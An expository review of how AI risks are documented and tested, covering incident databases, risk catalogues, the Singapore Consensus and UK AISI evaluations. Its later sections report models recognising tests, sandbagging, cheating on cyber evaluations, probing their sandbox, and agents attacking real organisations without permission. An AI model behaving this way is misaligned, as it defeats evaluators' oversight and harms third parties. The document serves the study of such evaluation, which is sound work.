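An incident database starts from events. The editors of the AI Incident Database look for an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated, according to *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). They record what public sources claim and do not try to establish whether each claim is true, so an entry is weaker evidence than a court's finding or an accident investigator's report.

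Members of the public submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors accept or reject them under rules that grow to cover new kinds of case. Each incident must have at least one report by a third party, as *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes. The definition of an incident excludes risks that have not yet produced an event. By 2022, submissions about such risks had piled up in the review queue, and McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, called them "issues" to distinguish them from incidents.

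The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that covers some of these cases. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as involving actual harm, for example to health, critical infrastructure, human rights, property or the environment, and a hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm. The release of a tool that strips the safeguards from AI models would probably count as a hazard before anyone had misused it. Experts had not agreed on a definition of an AI incident by July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Comparing the totals of two databases is therefore of very little use.

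Both databases find their incidents in news articles, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, and this skews them badly. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) likens the route into a database to a funnel. Someone has to recognise the harm as an AI failure and disclose it, and a reporter has to think it worth covering. An American chatbot that produces something shocking and goes viral will pass every stage, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may harm far more people without any journalist noticing.

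The biases multiply across stages. Suppose there are four stages, and one kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each while another has a 50% chance. About 66% of the first kind would reach the database, but only 6% of the second. If the two were equally common, the database would contain about ten times as many cases of the first kind as of the second.

Incident records are especially likely to miss slow harms. A child may gradually become dependent on a chatbot without any single event that someone could report, and *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* warns that such harms are probably more common than the incident record suggests. Every account in the paper's collection comes from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none comes from the affected child.

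Trends in incident counts are also unreliable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis for insurers that compares incidents with the growth of AI use, describes two opposing biases. Public excitement about AI leads to more reports, so incidents seem to rise with use even if the true rate is flat. As AI becomes routine, newspapers lose interest and report a smaller share of the harms. The paper's guess is that underreporting is much the larger bias. A government that saw the count double in a year could not tell from this alone whether AI had become more dangerous.

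News reports also usually contain too little detail to explain why something went wrong. Developers hold better records, but outsiders can't analyse them. Under a draft of the European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, signatories would give authorities the chain of events behind a serious incident and an analysis of its root cause. Public databases would benefit only if the authorities then published some of this information.

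### A catalogue for people who write standards

General-purpose databases are designed for everyone, so an official with a specific job may have to sift through hundreds of irrelevant entries. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) wrote *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* mainly for the people drafting technical standards and codes of practice under the EU AI Act, who need wording that they can put straight into a document.

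Each item in their catalogue is either a risk source or a measure for managing risk, with a title and a short description in the style of a dictionary or introductory textbook. One risk source is the difficulty of filtering huge web datasets, which lets in inaccurate, toxic or deliberately poisoned material. One measure is to document how the developer collected and labelled the data. If the evidence for a measure is immature, its label includes the word "experimental".

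The catalogue's format suits its users in other ways too. Gipiškis and colleagues placed the catalogue in the public domain, so a standards committee can copy a paragraph without asking permission or crediting them. They left out advice about when to use each measure, because that decision belongs to the committee. They also left out most measures that international standards already describe.

They intend the list of risk sources as a checklist for safety engineers, who are most likely to fail at this stage by forgetting something. They warn that it is not exhaustive. The catalogue also appeared as a paper, with no refresh cycle like the repository's, and text that a committee pasted into a standard in 2025 could stay there long after the research had moved on. The MIT team has since built a living counterpart for measures. It holds 831 of them, from 13 frameworks, according to MIT AI Risk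 Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*

### Named risks and likely risks

Critics of these databases can fairly object that users can't tell from a list of named risks which ones to worry about. Gipiškis and colleagues define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. By that definition, their catalogue contains "risk sources" but no risks, and they leave the analysis of probability and severity to the user. Slattery and colleagues concede that their repository does not capture likelihood, severity or how risks interact.

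The repository's percentages measure what authors have written about, not the size of the risks. AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems themselves could be harmed, appears in 3% of the frameworks, and risks from many AI systems interacting appear in 7%. Slattery and colleagues blur this distinction when they suggest that regulators might address the 37% of risks attributed to human decisions through training requirements, and the 42% attributed to AI systems through technical standards. Those percentages are shares of entries, so they would shift if one author had split a single danger into twenty subcategories, even though the danger itself would be the same.

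The MIT team has tried to fill the gap in several ways. Its AI Incident Tracker uses a large language model to classify 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database and rate how severe the harm was in each. This usefully ties the categories to reported events. But MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the team has only spot-checked the ratings and has not yet validated them systematically. The tracker also inherits the biases of press coverage, and it can't be used to estimate probabilities, because nobody knows how many uses of AI passed without incident.

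*Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) describes another tool, which shows the risks, incidents and governance documents for each subdomain on one page. Researchers can use it to quickly find subjects with a large literature but few recorded incidents. Michaels and colleagues acknowledge that this is "co-location rather than synthesis" and leave readers to draw the connections. That is the hard part, because a subdomain with few recorded incidents might contain a rare harm, a common one that nobody reports, or a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

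The most serious attempt to add ratings is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey by five of the repository's authors. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. For each subdomain they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

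The experts estimated, on average, at least a 10% chance of catastrophe in 18 of the 24 subdomains if governments and companies add no new safeguards. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. When the experts assumed pragmatic and cost-effective safeguards, both estimates fell to about 12%. These estimates give policymakers at least a rough ranking of the risks by concern, which no count of frameworks could have provided.

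The study counted a harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, among other thresholds. A $100 billion loss is surely far more likely than a million deaths, so the one-in-five figure is not the chance of a million deaths. The ranking is also less clear than it looks, since the average severity scores of the top five subdomains all lie between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale.

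It is also unclear how well calibrated the experts are. They are specialists in AI risk with no proven record as forecasters, some nominated themselves, and they rated the subjects closest to their own work. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge all of this, and add that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. They say the results are broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but this offers limited reassurance because a tenfold error would turn 20% into 2%.

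The ratings also apply only to the 24 subdomains, so a user who opens an entry in the repository can't see how likely that particular harm is. "Weapons and cyberattacks", for example, covers both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone criminal with a chatbot. To get even these broad ratings, the team had to put three rounds of questions to a large panel between September and November 2025. Like a panel's report, the ratings record expert judgement at the time, and they will not change when a curator adds an entry.

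## The case for listing open questions

Expert ratings go out of date as quickly as the AI models they concern, but questions tend to last longer. In April 2025, more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research, and published them as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). A second meeting led to a revised edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Both editions state that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour", but they give different examples. The 2025 edition cites a model that gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw that people discovered only after its release. The 2026 edition cites a competition whose entrants found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards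 of 19 AI systems.

Supporters of listing open questions think that a list is more useful than a summary of findings when the findings change within months, because the questions stay relevant longer. A funder can do more with "nobody knows how to make safeguards survive retraining" than with a summary of what last year's models could do. A list also limits what people can claim. If current tests cannot rule out a dangerous capability, a developer whose testers did not find it can truthfully say only that they did not find it. The International AI Safety Report includes evidence gaps that serve the same purpose, but it puts them after the findings, where a busy reader may not reach them.

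### What an entry contains

The most carefully structured list is in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and 27 colleagues, 2026). The paper covers the five stages of risk management set out in international standards: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. For each step, it describes what the standards require, explains what frontier AI makes harder, and lists a few open problems. It defines these as unresolved issues about how organisations should manage AI risks, so the list covers methods and procedures more than the dangers themselves.

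Each entry has a question, a "Who" line that names the groups best placed to work on it, and a "Type" line. The three types are questions scientists don't agree on, conflicts between AI practice and established risk management, and failures to do what people agree should be done. The type matters because each problem needs a different response. More research may help with the first, while the last probably needs incentives or enforcement.

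One entry concerns what developers do with the results of capability assessments. Older industries start by deciding how much risk they will accept. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. If a model reaches a given level of ability, the developer must add specified safeguards.

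Ziosi and colleagues object that a capability is only a proxy for risk. Bengio and colleagues identify the same gap in the evidence on biological and chemical weapons. Two models with the same score on a biology test could pose very different risks if one is free to download and the other runs on a service monitored for misuse. It is also hard to judge whether safeguards are strong enough when nobody has said how much risk would be acceptable.

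The entry's question is therefore how to define acceptable risk so that it is meaningfully linked to harm. Under "Who", it lists developers' safety and policy teams, standards bodies, researchers in risk governance, ethics and safety engineering, and affected members of the public. Its type is a conflict with established risk management. A government can see from this that more capability tests will not answer the question, which requires a decision about how much harm to tolerate and a method for connecting test scores to that decision. Some partial answers exist, such as modelling specific scenarios and setting numerical tiers of risk. Until developers adopt something like them, a model's being below the threshold does not show that its risk is acceptable.

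Of the ten such entries in the planning chapter, five describe conflicts with established risk management and five describe failures of implementation, so none is listed because scientists disagree. A government that funded only laboratory research in response would address none of them.

Some of the labels are debatable. Many developers report marginal risk, the extra risk a model adds over a baseline, but they choose different baselines, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If each release is only slightly riskier than the last, the total risk can rise a long way unnoticed. Ziosi and colleagues class this as a failure of implementation, which they define as happening despite consensus. Yet they also write that organisations have no shared baseline, which sounds more like a lack of consensus.

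The "Who" lines are helpful but weak. Nine of the ten planning entries list AI developers, usually along with researchers or standards bodies, but none lists a particular organisation, so a company can agree that a question is important and leave it to others.

Ziosi and colleagues have paired the paper with a living online repository to help people find gaps, coordinate and avoid duplicating work. A list of unanswered questions needs something like this, because a published paper does not change when someone answers one of its questions. They may extend the work to activities they left out to keep it manageable, such as monitoring and reporting. But they do not say in the introduction how often they will update the list or what would make them remove a question.

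### How the Singapore Consensus came about

The Singapore Consensus covers technical research but not policy. A planning committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, drafted the 2025 edition before a meeting on 26 April 2025. They drew on the International AI Safety Report and 13 earlier sets of research priorities, including lists by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. Participants from 11 countries commented on the draft in writing and in person, and the edition appeared twelve days after the meeting.

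The second round followed the same pattern but took longer. A steering committee of 14 and the participants commented on an updated draft, over 100 people from 13 countries met on 18 and 19 May 2026, and the result came out in July. The contributors included staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and officials from several governments. Chinese and American companies could put their employees' names to the same list partly because the organisers looked for areas of mutual interest, in which rivals lose little by sharing what they learn. Aircraft manufacturers already share safety information on this basis.

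The organisers use "consensus" loosely. They say they designed the text to bring together points of broad consensus, but their account of the process mentions no vote and no procedure for recording dissent. Contributors took part as individuals, so the list does not bind their employers.

### What changed between the editions

Anyone who wants to know what happened to a particular question has to put the two editions side by side. The main changes are these:

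| Topic in 2025 | Treatment in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Metrology, the science of measurement | No section of its own; some of it comes under "System evaluations" |
| Targeted model editing, which makes precise changes to a model | No section |
| Model organisms, models built with a known flaw to test safety methods | No section |
| Corrigibility, whether an AI agent will let people correct it or shut it down | No section; the companion report on agents covers "interruptibility" |
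| "AGI and ASI control problem" | Now "Controlling and evaluating highly capable AI systems" |
| "Robustness testing" | Now "Red-teaming" |
| Resistance to tampering, part of a section on robustness | A full section on open-weight models |
| Societal resilience, one paragraph | One of the four main parts |
| No equivalent section | Safer AI agents |
| No equivalent section | Developers' internal use of their own models |

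The executive summary of the 2026 edition explains the main additions. For example, societal resilience became a main part because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. The summary does not mention any removals. The removal of model organisms is especially odd, because the 2025 edition had called the topic important and cited a survey that found too little work on it. A reader can't tell whether researchers filled that gap in fourteen months or the writers lost interest. Model editing seems to have been removed by accident, or at least untidily, since the introduction to the 2026 chapter on building systems still lists it among the topics.

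Some questions became more practical. In 2025, the possibility that a model behaves differently when it thinks it is in a simulation got a brief mention under the theory of idealised agents. By 2026 it had its own heading, because it had started to undermine real tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 4.6 remarked on being tested so often that the results could not be reliable evidence of how well aligned it was.

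The 2026 edition is also more doubtful about some methods. The 2025 edition said that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand a model by studying its internal workings, "uniquely" allows people to assess what goes on inside a model. The 2026 edition says it is unclear whether the method has much unique practical value. It also adds a warning that scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems help to supervise stronger ones, could make matters worse if developers use it to build systems that people cannot monitor. Knowing about these changes would help a funder a great deal, but the text does not point them out.

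The 2026 chapters on assessing, building and controlling AI systems do not label any topic as answered, though most topics have short notes on updates, advantages and challenges that record progress. The summary for policymakers comes closest to calling a question answered. It describes the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images as comparatively mature and says that the main obstacles are standardisation, adoption and safeguards that people can easily remove.

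Knowledge about a question can change a lot while the question stays open, and a list that only says "open" doesn't show this. Research on tampering is an example. In 2025, attackers could often undo the protections of an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and modify, with dozens of steps of retraining. The best methods in the 2026 edition withstood several hundred steps. One team also removed text about biological hazards from a model's original training data, which made the model over ten times more resistant to relearning the material than protections added later did. These results come from different tests, so they don't measure the rate of improvement.

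The most troubling change concerns loss of control, in which AI systems escape human control with no clear way to regain it. The 2025 edition quoted the International AI Safety Report's statement that experts disagree widely about how likely this is, with some finding it implausible and others expecting it. The 2026 section omits that statement but cites no evidence that experts now agree. A list of open questions especially should include a disagreement this large.

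### Lists by governments

Governments also publish lists of open questions, and unlike other lists, these are backed by an organisation that wants the answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* is a "snapshot in time" of the work the institute is doing or would like others to do. It covers six areas of risk, including cyber misuse, criminal misuse and AI systems that act without meaningful human oversight, and two areas on measuring what models can do. The institute prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes worse, and that a government-backed body is best placed to study.

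The objectives are often more specific than those in the Singapore list. One is to find out whether AI lets less skilled people carry out cyberattacks they otherwise couldn't. The institute expects to run uplift studies, so a reader can see what kind of result would help answer the question. It has the technical staff to run these studies itself, whereas the Singapore organisers have to hope that others will do the research.

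The AI Security Institute, however, says its work is too sensitive for it to disclose all of its methods and objectives. It gives no details of its work on dual-use science (science that could help both medicine and weapons), and only a sample of future topics for each of its other areas. Outside researchers therefore can't assume that the institute has no questions about biological weapons just because its agenda lists none.

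UK government departments also publish "areas of research interest", which list questions they would like outside researchers to help with. The lists come from officials with decisions to make, so they can include questions that AI researchers would find dull, such as what a safeguard would cost a small hospital. But an official may not know enough about the technology to ask the right question, which is the opposite of the Singapore list's weakness. Government testing bodies have also started to publish open questions about measurement through their international network.

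### What the lists leave out

Ziosi and colleagues cite David Hilbert's 1900 list of unsolved mathematical problems as a precedent for their approach. Hilbert had a big advantage, because mathematicians mostly agree on what counts as a proof. There is no such test for a question like "How can organisations meaningfully engage affected stakeholders?", and two people could read the same ten studies and disagree about whether the studies had answered it. Few entries in these lists specify what evidence would settle the question, and without that a researcher can't tell when to stop and a funder can't tell whether the funding helped.

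Some entries can't be settled. Both editions of the Singapore Consensus list disagreement about how AI should behave as a problem and call it fundamentally unsolvable. Ziosi and colleagues likewise warn that some of the problems they list will need constant management instead of a solution. Listing such problems is reasonable, since ignoring them would be worse, but readers need to know which entries research could settle and which will stay on the list permanently.

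The lists also do little to rank their questions. The 2026 edition's summary for policymakers groups priorities under seven policy areas and gives those that experts consider most urgent in each. Under cyber misuse, these include better threat models, harder tests, tools for defenders, monitoring of groups of agents, stress tests of open models and shared reporting of incidents. A funder who can afford only one gets no advice on which to choose. Leaving out a ranking probably made the consensus possible, since a hundred people who agree that six things matter may well disagree about their order.

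Ziosi and colleagues warn against using the number of open problems to judge which stage of risk management is in the worst shape. Many of the problems they list became visible only because researchers had already made progress, and an area may have few entries because nobody understands it well enough to ask good questions.

Another objection is that researchers who write such lists may favour their own work. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, sat on the planning committee for the 2025 edition and helped to coordinate the writing. That edition's example of promising research on the risk of losing control is a programme by "an MIT group", and the reference list shows Tegmark as one of the group's four authors. Both editions recommend work on "Scientist AI", a system that would check the actions of AI agents, and the idea comes from a paper led by Bengio. Stephen Casper was a lead writer of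 the 2026 edition, and its section on open-weight models cites one paper led by Casper six times in about two pages.

None of this proves the choices were bad. The people best able to say what a field doesn't know are usually those who work in it, and they work on what they think is important. The scepticism about scalable oversight in the 2026 edition shows that the writers can criticise a fashionable method. But a funder would want to know about these connections, and the writers could mark contributors' own papers, as the International AI Safety Report does for papers by companies.

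The field is also small enough for the same people to write several lists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* shares at least five contributors with the 2026 Singapore Consensus, including Casper and Brian Tse of the Chinese organisation Concordia AI. Peter Slattery and Rokas Gipiškis, who led the work on the risk repository and the catalogue for standards writers, also co-wrote *Open Problems*. Agreement between lists is therefore weak confirmation, as is agreement between the two expert assessments.

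### Questions with a deadline

Forecasting questions avoid several of these problems. Forecasters give the probability that an event will happen by a certain date, and a resolution rule written in advance specifies what will count as "yes" and who will decide. The Forecasting Research Institute, which worked on the capability forecasts in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, puts questions about AI to a standing panel of experts.

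One open question is how to make safeguards on open-weight models resist tampering. A forecasting version might be whether, by the end of 2027, an independent team will publish a test in which an open-weight model still cannot help with a list of dangerous biology tasks after 10,000 steps of retraining. The rule for settling the forecast would have to specify who counts as independent, which tasks to use and what score counts as help. Writing that rule would force people to define "resist", which the Singapore list never does.

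The question would close at the end of 2027, whatever the answer. Until then, the panel's forecasts would give a funder information that a plain list of open questions lacks. If nearly all the experts gave the event a 2% chance, the funder would learn that they expect current methods to fail. If their answers ranged from 5% to 90%, the funder would know that they disagree and could ask the experts at each end what evidence would change their minds.

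A precise forecasting question can resolve as "yes" while the open question remains, though. For example, a model might pass the 10,000-step test and then fail against an attacker who used a different method. Question writers are also likely to prefer events that are easy to check, such as benchmark scores, over more important harms that are harder to detect. And some entries can't be turned into forecasts. Experts can predict what level of risk regulators will accept in 2030, but their predictions wouldn't settle what level regulators should accept.

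The two formats therefore work better together. The broad question stays on the list, and a few dated questions beneath it show whether anyone is making progress. But a dated question about what AI models can do will resolve properly only if someone with access to the models runs the test before the deadline.

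## The case for testing models directly

Government institutes can run such tests themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in, to see whether an AI model could take it over. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed.

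Supporters of direct testing think governments need more evidence from such tests. An expert panel has to wait for researchers to publish and then compare studies that used different models, tasks and prompts. A public institute can give every new model the same test, often before its release, so a change in the score probably reflects a change in the models. The institute also has no AI model to sell, and it can ask security agencies for help with dangerous subjects.

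### How AISI made the Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies for its first two years, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. On 18 December 2025, it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public account of how the best models were changing. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, issued the same day, calls the report a "shared evidence base".

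The Trends Report draws on tests of more than 30 AI systems and covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025. Its subjects are cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the ability to work autonomously, loss of control, safeguards, and effects on society such as political persuasion.

The testers used software to mark short answers and hacking exercises. A language model scored longer answers, such as instructions for a laboratory procedure, from 1 to 10, with a score below 5 meaning that an essential step was missing. To check these scores, the institute had some of the procedures tried in a laboratory. People with PhDs or similar experience answered many of the same questions to provide a baseline. Experts measured safeguards by timing how long they needed to get around them.

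To produce trend lines, the testers normally had each model attempt each task ten times, then averaged its success rates across the tasks. They calculated the margin of error by dividing the standard deviation of the task success rates by the square root of the number of tasks. They used the number of tasks, not attempts, because repeating one task shows how reliably a model does that task but little about how it would do on others.

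The charts then plot the best score any model had achieved so far against release date. A line like this can never fall, and it doesn't show how the typical model performs. The dates also introduce a small bias. For some models released before 2025, the institute tested a later version but plotted it at the original release date, which probably makes the early scores too high and the improvement since then look slower than it was.

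These are some of the main results:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
| Expert-level cyber tasks | No model completed any | First model to complete any, 2025 |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
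| Expert time needed to break a model's safeguards on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a different model released six months later |

The cyber results are easy to overstate. AISI sums them up as a move from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to expert-level tasks in 2025. But models in 2023 failed more than nine out of ten apprentice-level tasks, and the best models in 2025 still failed half of the apprentice-level tasks. The levels also aren't defined consistently. An apprentice has less than one year of experience in the summary and one to three years in the glossary.

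The comparisons with experts are relative to the experts' own scores. On biology questions, models scored up to 60% higher than experts, but the experts scored only 38%, so the best model scored about 61%. On troubleshooting laboratory work, the best score was almost 90% above the experts' 44%, or roughly 83%. These are impressive results, but a reader who sees "90% better than human experts" may imagine a larger gap.

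The most useful biological result comes from an uplift study in which AISI asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, compared with people who had only the internet. (If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have.) The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so the effect was probably large. Writing feasible instructions is easier than carrying them out. AISI adds that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but it gives no figures for this.

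AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions of the Trends Report, but its blog listed no second edition by 26 October 2026. It has published results on individual models and subjects as they became ready. One 2026 post reports that the length of cyber tasks models can complete has been doubling every few months, whereas the Trends Report put the doubling time at roughly eight months. Anyone who relies on the Trends Report therefore also needs to check the blog for newer results.

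### Making results comparable

Giving every model the same test doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because scores depend heavily on elicitation, the methods used to draw out a model's abilities. In one experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving the software around a model, which raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The model also needed only about 13% as much text processing as before to reach a 25% success rate. AISI later found that allowing agents more computing power changed both their scores and how fast frontier capabilities appeared to improve.

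The choice of test settings makes it hard to draw an accurate trend line. Testers who keep their old settings may underestimate new models that can use better tools, but if they improve the settings, some of the apparent progress in AI will come from better testing.

The institutes have tried to agree on an answer through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its current name in December 2025. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, with the UK as coordinator in 2026. China is not a member. National politics also affects the network, since NIST (2026), the US standards agency, says the American institute will use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

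The network's first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends always grading answers the same way. Prompts and settings can differ between models when the aim is to measure the best each model can do. Testers should adjust these settings on one set of questions and report results from another set they haven't looked at. Otherwise they may find settings that just happen to work on the final test.

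This is sensible advice, but the document covers only tests that software can grade. It leaves out uplift studies, attempts to break safeguards, and most of the special problems of testing agents. Many of the most worrying results in the Trends Report come from these kinds of testing. The network plans to work on agent testing next.

It has also published a list of open questions. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out five in February 2026:

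- Should testers start from a "risk model", a theory of how the ability they are measuring could lead to real harm?
- What should testers do first when they are short of money, people and time?
- What information should they share, and what should they keep secret?
- How flexible should templates for reporting results be?
- How should testers assess whole AI systems and not only the models inside them?

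AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the answers that network members published to three of these questions when they met in Seoul in July. The French institute recommended first identifying which results would change someone's decision, then running a small test to see whether a bigger one is worthwhile. Canada's institute wrote about disclosure. The guidance document adds more open questions, such as how to detect a model's recognition that it is being tested when its output doesn't mention this.

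The third answer, Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), advises testers to reproduce the real product, including its tools, memory and filters, and to use tasks like those its users would give it. But it concedes that results from such tests are difficult to compare across products. A hospital's chatbot and a bank's payment agent need different tests. This is a problem for the whole approach, because comparability is supposed to be the main advantage of direct testing, and tests lose it as they become more realistic.

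### Concordia AI's risk index

Organisations outside government can also test models. Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform with a report for the third quarter of 2025. The platform tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

Concordia gives each model a capability score, based on tests of potentially dangerous knowledge and skills, and a safety score, based on behavior such as refusing harmful requests and resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards. The risk index rises with the capability score and falls with the safety score. GPT and Claude models had consistently low indices, and they were the only families that consistently scored above 80 out of 100 on resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards.

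In the year before the report, the highest index reached by any model rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The rise for cyberattacks might have come from a model that was better at hacking or from one with weaker safeguards, and a government would want to know which. The index doesn't measure how likely or harmful cyberattacks are, so the rise doesn't mean that they became 31% more likely or more harmful.

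Like the lines in the Trends Report, the highest index so far can't fall. Concordia found that the indices of DeepSeek and Qwen models rose and then fell in three of the four areas, and the headline percentages wouldn't show an improvement like this.

Concordia names the models it tests, so readers can see which developers are doing badly. But it relies heavily on published benchmarks, which developers can train on, and the choice of benchmark greatly affects the results. For example, 40% of models refused more than four-fifths of one set of harmful biology questions, but only 15% refused that share of another set. An index built from different tests might therefore rank the same models differently.

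### Secrecy and access

AISI, by contrast, left model names out of the Trends Report and withheld details of its most dangerous tasks, so outsiders can't repeat those tests or check them for mistakes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a similar complaint in August 2026 about the US government's secret evaluations. It argued that they give worried people no real assurance, and that the public may suspect companies of winning approval through political connections.

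*What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute's paper published by Canada's industry department (ISED), says testers should be as open as possible but withhold questions about making weapons, working methods for defeating safeguards, and enough of each test to stop developers from training on it. They can still explain how they wrote and checked the questions, give margins of error, and disclose their ties to developers. Governments and other trusted bodies could see more than the public.

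This is a good argument for keeping the questions secret, but it doesn't justify hiding the models' names. AISI says it wanted to show trends, not compare companies. It has since named models in many of its posts, which makes those results much more useful to anyone deciding whether to use a particular model.

Access is a harder problem. The institute tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements, and in September 2026 there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also cites a letter in which the institute said that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including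 Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology can't assume any arrangement is permanent.

Developers who grant access may not grant enough. The institute often can't retrain a model, so it can't check what a determined attacker might get from it after extra training. Deeper access would give more accurate results, but it would also make the model easier to steal or tamper with. An institute that depends on a company's goodwill also has a reason to avoid upsetting it, whether or not this affects the results.

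The institute has responded by cooperating with developers. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026) says that the institute wants to help the industry develop good practice and does not seek to impose requirements. This probably helps it keep access to developers' models, but leaves it with little recourse if a developer refuses. It can test models that anyone can download without the developer's cooperation. AISI tested two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their cyber abilities were four to seven months behind those of the best closed models.

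### Models that recognise tests or cheat

A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models were planning to underperform and found none. In a few cases, though, models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently.

The search relied largely on what models wrote while working through a task, so it could have missed a model that did not write down its intentions. AISI has also tried "deception probes", which look for signs of sandbagging in a model's internal activity. They worked well on small models but were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complicated task.

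Tests are also difficult to disguise. In April 2026, the institute put an AI agent in an isolated environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators.

Cheating distorts results in the opposite direction, by inflating scores. A model might search for the answers online or find a solution file left in the test environment. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. NAAIMES recommends turning off internet access where possible, reading the records of what models did, and using software to search for cheating when there are too many records to read. It also wants testers to report any sign that a model recognised the test. These measures should catch crude cheating, but NAAIMES acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without saying so.

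Tests can also do harm. During a 2026 cyber evaluation meant to be routine, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI disclosed the incident, investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply-chain attack, and tightened its security. In October it said some of this work was unfinished. An institute that tests more capable models more realistically will have to spend more on containing them.

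### Tests that run out of difficulty

Institutes also need tests that the best models can't already pass. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In 2026, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because only 5 of its 228 tasks are that long. One more success on those five tasks raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. AISI used METR's method for the cyber trend in the Trends Report, so it also needs very long tasks, which are expensive to write and check.

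Zero Energy shows how quickly a new test can become too easy. The institute spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

The test was easier than a real attack on a well-run company. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a mistake in the setup gave the models more access to internal systems than the testers intended. The institute had also turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and a real attacker would have to avoid detection by a security team. However, the institute thinks the models can probably do more than it measured.

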